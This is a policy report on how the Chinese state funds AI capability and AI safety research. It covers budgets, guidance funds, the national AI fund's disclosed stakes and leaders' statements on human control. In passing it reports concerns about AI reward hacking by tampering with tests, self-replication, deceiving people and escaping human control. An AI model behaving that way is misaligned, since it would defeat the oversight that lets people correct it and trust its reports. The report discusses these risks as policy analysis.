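# Chinese State Funding for AI Capability and for AI Safety Research

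## How the Chinese state pays for AI, and what counts as safety research

The Chinese state finances artificial intelligence through budgets, research grants, investment funds, banks and laboratories, while its leaders say the technology must stay under human control. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI development (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). Does state spending reflect this position?

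No official figure for spending on AI safety is known, so any estimate requires adding up separate funding channels and then deciding which projects count as safety research.

This report gives sums in yuan, then in dollars at the exchange rate for the relevant year. The rates are about 7.2 yuan to the dollar for 2024, 7.3 for 2025 and 6.9 for 2026. If a sum is spread over several years, it is converted at the rate for the year the state announced it. Where a source gives only dollars, so does this report.

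### Who pays

The Ministry of Finance, which runs the central budget, put central spending on science and technology at 387.7 billion yuan ($53 billion) in 2025 in its *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). The plan for 2026 is 426.4 billion yuan ($62 billion), according to Wang Keju's *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (2026). CGTN's *Finance minister* (2026) gives a much larger figure for 2026, nearly 1.3 trillion yuan ($188 billion). Most of the difference is local government money. Local governments pay for much the larger share of science spending, according to *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

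Neither total shows AI spending separately. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* explains that the published budget has no detailed national breakdown and lists only a handful of categories at the central level. One of them, "science and technology," covers everything from telescopes to chip design. Ministries also fund individual projects. In July 2026, the industry ministry and six other departments opened bidding on 24 tasks in fields that include AI, humanoid robots and computing power, according to *China launches innovation task program targeting AI, robotics and key tech* (Ma, 2026).

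Research grants come mainly from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's largest funder of basic research. Its science fund has 41.86 billion yuan ($6.1 billion) for 2026 (CGTN, 2026). The fund will support nearly 70,000 projects across all the sciences, according to Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026).

Guidance funds are state-backed investment funds that buy shares in companies in sectors the government favours. Ministries set up the national ones, including the 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) national AI fund of January 2025, and provinces and cities run many of the rest. Their capital comes from taxes, land sales, state-owned firms and banks, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford brief on work by the economists Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman. The funds invested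 $912 billion over about a decade, 23 percent of it in AI-related firms. "AI-related" can be a loose term. The brief refers to 1.4 million AI-related firms in one passage and to just over 9,000 AI firms, identified by keywords in company registrations, in another. Capability spending, like safety spending, is therefore hard to define.

State banks lend to technology firms under pressure from financial regulators. Outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology firms stood at 3.27 trillion yuan ($454 billion) at the end of 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). That total covers all technology, and borrowers must repay most of it. State-owned firms, above all the three big telecom operators, also invest on their own account. The figure usually cited for this is a forecast of 490 billion yuan ($67 billion) of corporate AI investment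 in 2025, but it can't be used to measure state money because it also includes Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are private.

Local governments add their own subsidies and funds, such as the 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) fund for AI and robotics that Shenzhen set up in 2025. Their spending is the hardest to track, so any total for local AI funding is a minimum. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes that local governments keep some financing vehicles and funds outside the Finance Ministry's definitions. The International Monetary Fund includes them and puts China's public deficit for 2026 at 14.2 percent of GDP, compared with just over 8 percent in the official budgets. In March 2026, the Ministry of Finance complained that some local governments still offer irregular subsidies to attract investment, despite repeated bans.

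State laboratories receive money through several channels at once. The Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one in ten Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, meaning research on preventing severe harm from the most advanced systems, according to a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that tracks the field, cited in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The laboratory also trains large models, so its budget can't be classed entirely as capability or safety funding. CnAISDA, which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), is a network of existing institutions of this kind.

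### Announced, committed and disbursed money

In March 2025 the head of China's planning agency told reporters that a new state venture capital fund would bring in nearly one trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years from local governments and private firms, as GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* reported. The agency and the Finance Ministry then launched the fund with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The trillion was announced money, nine-tenths of which the state hoped others would supply. The 100 billion is committed money, which backers have promised to a fund or project. Disbursed money is money that has been paid out, and most funds don't make that amount visible to outsiders.

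The amounts differ widely between these stages. Georgetown University's CSET found that by 2022 officials had set up 2,107 guidance funds with a combined target of 12.84 trillion yuan ($1.86 trillion), but the funds had raised about half of that, 6.51 trillion ($940 billion). Leaving out funds for public-private infrastructure, Leia Wang gives 6.44 trillion yuan ($895 billion) in commitments at the end of 2024, against a target of 10.39 trillion ($1.44 trillion). Even these commitments are registered capital, which a fund's backers may take years to pay in.

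Central government science spending in 2025 reached 97.4 percent of the planned amount, so a budget line is a fair estimate of actual spending, unlike a fund's target.

Funds make state spending harder to count in two more ways. First, the state can take capital back out. The Ministry of Finance reports that spending from the central state capital budget fell 16.6 percent in 2025, mainly because the state redeemed part of what it had put into investment funds. Second, the same yuan can be counted several times. The 2025 venture fund invests in regional funds, which invest in sub-funds, usually run by private investors, which buy shares in companies. Adding up the registered capital at each level would count one yuan three times. The Stanford brief deals with this by tracing money from 1,863 government funds through 6,514 intermediate ones, tying more than 90 percent of it to particular firms.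 Without such data, the only safe method is to count at a single level.

### Grants, loans and shares

Companies do not have to repay grants. For example, CSET found that the start-up iDeepWise won a state-backed AI competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan ($75,400) in prize money plus 20 million yuan ($3 million) in research subsidies over three years.

In China, a fund that buys shares in a company often has a contract to enforce a return, and much investment on these terms is close to a loan. Leia Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a deadline for going public or a revenue or valuation target. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable.

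These different kinds of funding can be compared by their grant equivalent, which is the part of an investment or loan that is a subsidy, after subtracting what a private investor would have provided on the same terms. If a state bank lends a chip designer 100 million yuan for a year at 3 percent when a private lender would have charged 5 percent, the subsidy is about 2 million yuan. If a guidance fund pays 100 million yuan for a stake that a private investor would have bought for 80 million, the subsidy is 20 million. If no private investor would have invested at any price, the subsidy approaches the full sum, less whatever the state can expect to recover.

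This matters for the comparison because safety research and AI capability receive different kinds of funding. Of the 28 key safety research groups counted by Concordia AI, 20 are at universities, according to EconoTimes. Universities rely on grants and do not sell shares, while chip makers and model developers get loans and equity. Comparing the two at face value treats money the state gives away the same as money it hopes to recover, which makes safety look like a smaller part of the state's effort than it is.

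### What anquan covers

Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) warned in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* that Chinese figures may be too poorly defined in timing, source and purpose to support comparisons with American ones. For safety research, purpose is the least clear of the three because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security".

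Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All Anquan Is the Same"), borrows a distinction between safety and security, both of which are called *anquan* in Chinese. Safety concerns harm the system does to its surroundings, and security concerns threats to the system from its surroundings. A self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian without any fault or attack has a safety problem. A car that accepts a forged software update from a hacker has a security problem, which may then become a safety problem. Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, wants engineers to use another word, *anbao*, for security. He argues that the shared word carries over into titles, keywords and database fields, where context no longer shows which meaning is intended. Searching a grant database for "AI anquan" therefore doesn't separate safety projects from security projects.

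Official texts mix the "safety" and "security" senses of the word. The English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee TC260, uses both "sustainable security" and "AI safety risks" where the Chinese has the same word. An institution's name is also a poor guide to the kind of work it does. When the open-source agent OpenClaw caused alarm in 2026, the Beijing AI Safety Institute contributed a security audit tool, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

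"Safety" also has a political sense, which Zhao's pair of terms does not capture. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China released standards that require developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and guard against 31 risks. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by Alex Colville of China Media Project, reports that violations of "core socialist values" head the list. Colville uses this analysis to argue against researchers such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who sees worries about existential risk entering Chinese policy under the same word. The two readings are compatible, because the label now covers frontier risks as well as censorship. Frontier risks may still rank low within it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which accepts that people could lose control of advanced AI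 but gives this a medium-to-low priority because it thinks the danger is unlikely soon.

The label can even cover capability. The white paper translated in DigiChina's *Translation: Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* counts the deeper use of AI in cybersecurity and public safety as part of AI anquan. By that definition, a police force's purchase of a better surveillance model would count as AI safety spending.

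In Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), Jeff Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, argues that the security work can be a building block for handling more advanced systems. He gives the example of China's algorithm registry, which he thinks regulators could later use for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the security work entirely, but the registry's budget still does not count as funding for research on loss of control.

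### Three definitions of safety research

Since no single boundary will satisfy everyone, the count needs three.

- The narrow definition takes in frontier AI safety research only: work on preventing severe harm from the most advanced systems, such as loss of control or help with weapons.
- The middle definition adds robustness (whether a model holds up under odd or hostile inputs), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and model evaluation, even where the worry is everyday error.
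- The wide definition takes everything that carries the label AI anquan, including content control and cybersecurity.

The table uses five kinds of project to show what counts as safety research. It sorts them by content alone, regardless of whether the state paid for a given project.

| Project | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring whether AI agents can copy themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
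| Stopping agents from gaming their reward | Yes, and also capability | Yes, and also capability | Yes, and also capability |
| Testing whether coding models help with cyberattacks | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| Benchmark for hallucinations and data leaks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Question bank on core socialist values | No | No | Yes |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that Chinese researchers have published on self-replicating agents, work that is easy to classify. The coding test is harder to classify. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control so low also found that most coding models lack adequate safeguards against offensive cyber use. That finding belongs under the narrow definition if the attacks could cause severe harm, and under the middle one if they are petty crime. The hallucination benchmark follows a state-led project that Chen (2026) reported in July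 in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

Research on reward hacking, also called reward gaming, serves both capability and safety. Reward hacking occurs when an agent in training finds a way to score well without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test. Fixing this makes the agent easier to control and a better product. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's work on the problem in October 2026. DeepSeek is a private company, but the same work at a state laboratory would be just as hard to classify. Such a project should count entirely as capability in the low estimate of safety funding and entirely as safety in the high one. Entering it under both headings in the same estimate would count the money twice.

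Projects also need to be classified by their content each year, because a project can change its subject without changing its name. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 that tested models for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", both frontier concerns. Its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The narrow definition therefore includes money for the first version but not for that update.

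## What Chinese leaders have said about keeping AI under control

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, spoke of "red lines" that AI must not cross. That spring, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China wanted to ensure human control of AI and make its behaviour easier to interpret and predict, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Since 2025, leaders have spoken about controlling AI more often and in more detail, and state spending on AI can be judged against their statements.

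### 2025: warnings and an action plan

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned at Davos on 21 January 2025 against unchecked international competition in AI. He called it a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected danger, and said China would not join a reckless race. He also said safety does not hold development back, because a driver who can't rely on the brakes can't accelerate with confidence. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and government action tended to accompany their use of the term about finance. Ding heads the Party commission for science and technology, so his view matters for research policy, but Concordia AI's account of the speech contains no spending pledge.

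Xi Jinping made his main remarks that year at Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders see only summaries. At the 28 February session on public security, he presented AI safety as a critical part of national security. The session grouped AI risks with natural disasters, unsafe food and drugs, and cyberattacks, as dangers that officials should try to prevent. Three days earlier, the government published a new National Emergency Response Plan that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor.

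In April the Politburo held a session on AI, where Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and also unprecedented risks and challenges (quoted in Zhang Xin, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, "How to Keep a Firm Grip on AI Governance"). Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, the expert who briefed the session, warned publicly three months later that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. It isn't known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

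Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 by saying that humans should always control AI and calling for more agreement between countries on how to balance development and safety. The government published only a summary of the speech. Concordia AI's staff attended, and its *Special Edition* (2025) notes that Li discussed some of these topics in more depth than the summary does.

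The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation. One is to increase investment in research and development on interpretability, transparency and safety. This is the closest any of these statements comes to a funding promise, but it gives no amount and is a proposal to all countries, not a Chinese budget item. The conference issued the plan in its own name, not the central government's, and Concordia AI could find no government body responsible for carrying it out.

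### Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi gave the keynote himself a year later, on 17 July 2026, and the government published the full text in Chinese and English. He made four points, with innovation first and safety second. On safety, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, Xi spoke of measures against loss of control, which is when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of the risk specifically for AI. In January he had raised the same risk at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

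The Chinese text goes further than the official English in two places. In English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", but the Chinese phrase, *fazhan he anquan bingzhong* (发展和安全并重), gives development and safety equal weight. The English version also states that countries should keep refining their measures against loss of control, while in the Chinese version those measures must improve more promptly the faster AI advances.

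"Equal weight" is a stock phrase in Chinese policy and does not promise an even split of the budget. The sentence about speed is a more useful standard. If state money for AI capability doubled while work on controlling AI did not increase, the state would fall short of what Xi asked for. But that work could include rules and inspections as well as research, so research spending measures only part of the commitment.

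The short English account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the sentence on human control but omits the one on loss of control.

Specialists disagree about how much to read into the speech. Arcesati points out that "controllable" in Chinese policy can also mean politically controlled, secure against hackers or built with domestic technology. She thinks Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks may reflect worry about the models themselves, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. An essay in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech had used a much broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power.

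Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, thinks the change is subtle but meaningful. Leaders used to leave safety for the end of their remarks, and they saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are near the frontier, China has to address other countries' concerns if it wants to be a credible leader. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. If the main motive is diplomacy, leaders could talk more about safety without giving it a larger share of the budget.

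In the speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, promised to bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries, and put the core AI industries at more than 1 trillion yuan ($145 billion). He gave no figure for safety research or for state spending on AI capability, so the lack of a safety figure doesn't show that he thinks safety research unimportant.

He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A Xinhua commentary the next day explained that development needs speed and depends on steadiness, and that the horse might run wild without reins. Like Ding's remark about brakes, the comparison treats safety as a condition for going fast. Neither man suggested that China should slow down.

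### Washington and the *Qiushi* essay

Xi repeated this message at the White House on 24 September 2026, telling President Trump that the two countries should maintain human control over AI and work together to prevent its misuse, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). At the welcome ceremony earlier that day, he said both countries were able and obliged to keep AI's development under human control at all times, Xinhua's Russian service reported. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted his appeal with Trump's resistance to curbs.

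The visit produced an agreement to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Both could help in a crisis, but neither funds research. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting adds little detail, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

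The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") on 16 November. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that in an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities, AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

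The essay is not a leader's statement, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. However, *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again on 27 November, so its inclusion was not accidental.

Qing Yuan's proposals are mild compared with the risks the essay describes. Qing Yuan calls for faster development and open sharing of "governance technology", such as trustworthy AI, risk identification, tracing software vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes. Most of this falls under the middle or wide definition of safety research, and little of it deals directly with a model that escapes human constraints. Qing Yuan wants risk control to keep pace with innovation but names no budget for it.

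### Concern, rules, research and money

The table sorts the main statements since 2025 by what each contains. The last two columns cover safety only.

| Statement | Concern about risk | Rules and cooperation | Research | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, January 2025 | Unchecked competition | Central role for the UN | None | None |
| Xi, February and April 2025 | Unprecedented risks; a matter of public security | Prevention in advance | None | None |
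| Li, July 2025 (summary) | Risks drawing wide attention | Global consensus | None | None |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Misuse and other risks | Shared testing, emergency response | Interpretability, transparency, safety | More investment, no sum |
| Xi, July 2026 | Loss of control | Laws, monitoring, early warning | None | None |
| Xi, September 2026 | Misuse and abuse | Dialogue with the United States | None | None |
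| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Threat to human survival | Laws, red lines | Governance technology | None |

None of the leaders said how much money, or what share of AI spending, should go to safety research. They mostly promised rules, which cost the state far less than laboratories do. Only the Action Plan and the *Qiushi* essay mention safety research, and neither is a leader's own statement.

Companies have promised resources more directly. Concordia AI reported that 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, pledged in December 2024 to give resources to dedicated safety teams and advance frontier safety research. Five more had joined by July 2025, when a new version replaced the research pledge with broader wording about preventing risks in "frontier fields". The pledges are voluntary and involve the companies' own money, so they don't count as state funding.

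### How official documents rank the risk

Regulators wrote about loss of control before Xi did. TC260's first safety framework, issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, stated that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and that no one could rule this out. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival. The third version, from September 2026, warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, as reported by Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

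"Loss of control" can also refer to more ordinary failures. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. This is useful engineering, but an agent deleting the wrong files is a very different problem from an agent competing with humans for power.

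These documents describe the risk without ranking it against others. CAICT's report of 24 November 2025 did rank it, putting loss of control at medium-to-low priority. According to Concordia AI, CAICT's researchers scored risks on severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries were less severe, but they were likely and the technology was mature, so they were given medium priority.

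This is a reasonable way to decide what inspectors should check this year, but it suits scientific research poorly because research takes years to produce results. A state that waits until a risk is likely before funding work on it will get the results late. CAICT's researchers seem to accept this, since they recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. They also observe that Chinese safety tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests give more weight to frontier risks.

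CAICT advises the government but doesn't speak for it. Its ranking also came eight months before Xi's Shanghai speech and a year before the *Qiushi* essay, so official priorities may have changed since.

Other official texts from the same month also covered AI risks unevenly. The State Council's white paper on arms control, published on 27 November 2025, described the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent", but did not discuss AI's part in biological, nuclear or cyber threats. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, an event organised by China's internet regulator, warned of risks to human survival, but the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

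### The scientists' minimum shares

Chinese scientists and executives have been more willing than politicians to say how much should go to AI safety. In November 2023 Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had just founded an AI company, proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, proposed that 10 percent of capital go to it. The same month, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan signed an international call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety, Sixth Tone reported. Yao has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance.

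Yao, Zhang and Xue later joined the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, his British-Canadian colleague Geoffrey Hinton and others in writing a May 2024 *Science* paper on managing extreme AI risks. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) translated the paper into Chinese.

The three proposals take percentages of different things, so the largest percentage doesn't necessarily mean the most money. Suppose a programme spends 100 million yuan, with 70 million going to chips and data centres and 30 million to research and development. A third of the research and development money is 10 million yuan. Zhang's tenth is the same amount if "capital" means the whole 100 million. Lee's fifth of the researchers would cost 2 million yuan, plus the computing power they use, if researchers' pay totals 10 million and everyone earns the same.

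The one-third target therefore isn't comparable to a safety share that counts chips and data centres as capability funding. In this example, a state that met the target exactly would have a safety share of 10 percent by that measure and would appear to fall far short.

The Chinese government is not known to have replied publicly to any of these proposals, though officials have had the chance to hear the arguments. Hinton and Yao met Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, shortly before the July 2025 conference, and Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", and the vice minister said China attached great importance to both.

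That same week Yao, Xue, Hinton, Bengio and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying signed the Shanghai Consensus, which warned that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. It called for investment in research on AI that is safe by design but, according to Concordia AI's summary, set no minimum share of funding for it.

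## The national AI fund and other state investment funds

China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, or national AI fund, has 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) of capital to invest in AI companies. By October 2026, its disclosed investments totaled less than a tenth of that, and the only one labeled as safety-related was a stake in a cybersecurity firm. No Chinese leader has specified an amount of funding for safety research.

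### How the fund works

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance set up the national AI fund together, according to *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025). The fund received approval on 17 January 2025, Qi reported in Hong Kong's *The Standard*.

The fund is legally a limited partnership, in which one partner manages the money and the others supply most of it. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) names the two partners. Big Fund III, the third phase of the state's semiconductor investment fund, supplies 60 billion yuan. The manager is Shanghai Guozhitou Equity Investment Management, usually called Guozhi Investment, which belongs to a Shanghai state asset manager. Guozhi Investment supplies the remaining 60 million yuan ($8 million), or 0.1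 percent of the capital.

Big Fund III was set up in May 2024 and has 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) of registered capital. Its 19 state backers include the Ministry of Finance and six large state-owned banks, according to *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025). Most of the money for AI companies therefore comes from the finance ministry, state banks and other state bodies, through a fund created to build a chip industry.

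In spring 2025 Zhang Jianhua, an official in the industry ministry's planning department, listed the AI fund's targets as computing power, algorithms, data and applications. He added that the fund would closely follow "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. He did not list safety as a target. The fund has a 13-year life, and Zhang called it "patient capital" that would invest early, in small companies and at the technical frontier.

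### What it has bought

Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, told reporters on 19 October 2026 that the fund had backed a batch of good projects. He did not name them or give a total. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) ("Industry Ministry: National AI Fund Has Backed a Batch of Projects") reports three disclosed direct investments, all in leading model developers: DeepSeek; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot; and Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generation business.

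The investment blog Zhantou Guancha (2026) combined company registrations with press reports in *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* ("AI Investments of Three National Funds"). It found about 16 deals and about 5.4 billion yuan ($780 million) of disclosed payments in the fund's first 21 months. The table lists six of the holdings.

| Company | Business | Fund's stake | Fund's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Language models | 0.28% | About 980 million yuan ($142 million) |
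| Kling AI | Video generation | About 1.14% | 1.4 billion yuan ($203 million) |
| Moonshot AI | Language models | Not given | Not given |
| iFlytek | Language models | 0.80% | Not given |
| Deep Robotics | Robots | 3.81% | Not given |
| Chaitin Tech | Cybersecurity | 8.95% | Not given |

The 5.4 billion is a minimum, and the true figure could be much higher, mainly because the size of the fund's investment in Moonshot is unknown. Zhantou Guancha reports that the fund led a round of more than $3.5 billion, while Caixin describes it only as a participant, and neither says how much the fund invested. A lead investor in a round that size could easily have invested several billion yuan.

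Company registrations usually show that the fund has bought shares but not what it paid. In July 2026, National Business Daily reported that the fund had become a shareholder in Aijie Kexin, a Beijing chip designer founded in 2023, whose registered capital rose from about 5.28 million yuan to 5.41 million. Any new shares the fund received were therefore at most about 2.4 percent of the company. The increase doesn't show the price, because investors normally pay far more for a share than its registered value. Sina reported that the fund took a stake in Shiyuan Technology, a Shenzhen company, in November, and the registration doesn't show the price of that stake either.

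The three deals Caixin lists don't fit the promise to invest early and in small companies. DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion yuan ($51 billion) after the fund invested, and Moonshot was worth $35 billion. Kling was worth about 123 billion yuan ($18 billion), based on the price of 1.4 billion yuan for a 1.14 percent stake. The chip designer is closer to what Zhang described.

### The DeepSeek investment

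In early May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Big Fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first outside financing. Bloomberg Law's *China’s Chip Fund in Talks to Lead DeepSeek Funding, FT Says* (2026) gives about $45 billion as the valuation of the whole company, not the amount DeepSeek hoped to raise. The size of the state funds supports this reading, since a $45 billion round would have come to about 310 billion yuan, five times the national AI fund's capital and nearly as much as Big Fund III's.

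The deal would have been the Big Fund's first known investment in a language-model company, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly seeks first funding round at 45 billion valuation* (2026). Instead, the two new shareholders that DeepSeek registered on 14 July were an investment vehicle called Hangzhou Chengli, with 8.52 percent, and the national AI fund, with 0.28 percent, according to Securities Times' *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) ("DeepSeek Completes First Round"). Big Fund III supplies nearly all of the AI fund's capital, so its money reached DeepSeek indirectly, as a small stake rather than the lead investment.

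At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, the two new stakes were worth about 31 billion yuan ($4.5 billion). The AI fund's 980 million yuan was about 3 percent of that. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) ("Details of DeepSeek's 100 Billion Yuan Financing"), relaying a report by The Information, puts the state's share of the first round at 2 percent. The percentages probably differ because the round is defined differently, but either way the state was a minor investor.

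Some state investment in AI would not turn up in a search for AI funds by name. Securities Times found that several big banks, including Bank of China and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, held indirect stakes in DeepSeek through the National Green Development Fund, an environmental fund.

State investors played a larger part in DeepSeek's second funding round, in October. The company raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, and state investors supplied about 27 percent, according to Eastmoney. That is about 28.5 billion yuan ($4.1 billion), more than five times what the national AI fund is known to have paid out. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes the state-backed investors as some of the country's most powerful institutions.

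Neither the AI fund nor the Big Fund is among the 31 new partners in the vehicle for this round. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* ("DeepSeek's 100 Billion Yuan Financing Closes") (Yang, 2026) lists the partners based on company registrations. The largest investors with state ties are China Mobile's investment arm and an arm of CITIC Securities, which each hold 7.65 percent of the vehicle, followed by a fund linked to the insurer China Life with 4.78 percent and China Telecom with 2.87 percent.

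The registrations give only percentages, but Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.57 percent of the vehicle, so the vehicle holds about 104.5 billion yuan. On that basis, China Mobile and CITIC Securities put in about 8 billion each, the China Life fund about 5 billion and China Telecom about 3 billion. These four investments total about 24 billion yuan ($3.5 billion), most of the state's share.

Whether to count this as state funding for AI is a matter of judgement. The telecom companies are state-owned, but they invest on their own account, and Yang reports that most industrial investors were looking for business with DeepSeek. Only a high estimate of capability funding should include the 28.5 billion.

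### Does any of the money go to safety?

Zhantou Guancha labels only one of the AI fund's known holdings, Chaitin Tech, as "AI *anquan*". Chaitin protects companies' networks and websites from attack, which counts as safety research under the wide definition but not under the narrow or middle one. The price of the stake isn't public, so the share of the fund's spending that meets the wide definition can't be calculated. Based on the fund's known holdings, the share is zero under the other two definitions.

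This count covers what the fund bought, but companies can spend an investor's money on many things. DeepSeek, for example, has published work on reward hacking and may use some of the capital it raised to pay for more. But none of the fund's known investment terms reserve money for safety, and DeepSeek said its first round was mainly for developing models and buying computing power, so the investment counts as capability funding.

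An investment fund is also poorly suited to supporting most safety research, because university groups have no shares to sell. A lack of safety spending by the fund is therefore weaker evidence about the state's priorities than a lack of safety research grants would be. The fund could still have backed companies that sell model testing or monitoring tools, but it is not known to have done so.

The China Internet Investment Fund, a separate national fund, was co-founded by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator behind much of the country's AI safety guidance. The fund's chairman names AI *anquan* as one of the areas it supports. Yet Zhantou Guancha sorts the fund's 36 known AI companies into 13 chip makers, nine robotics firms, six model developers, six application and data companies and two quantum-computing firms, and has no category for safety.

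### Other state funds

The national AI fund is one of many state investment funds. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a technology sector that thrives on state-backed investment. The table shows how much of each main fund is for AI, as far as outsiders can tell.

| Fund | Capital | Part for AI |
|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | All |
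| Big Fund III | 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) | The 60 billion above, plus an unknown part of its chip investments |
| State venture fund | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) at launch | Unknown; AI is one of several fields |
| Fund of central state-owned firms | 51 billion yuan ($7 billion) | Unknown |
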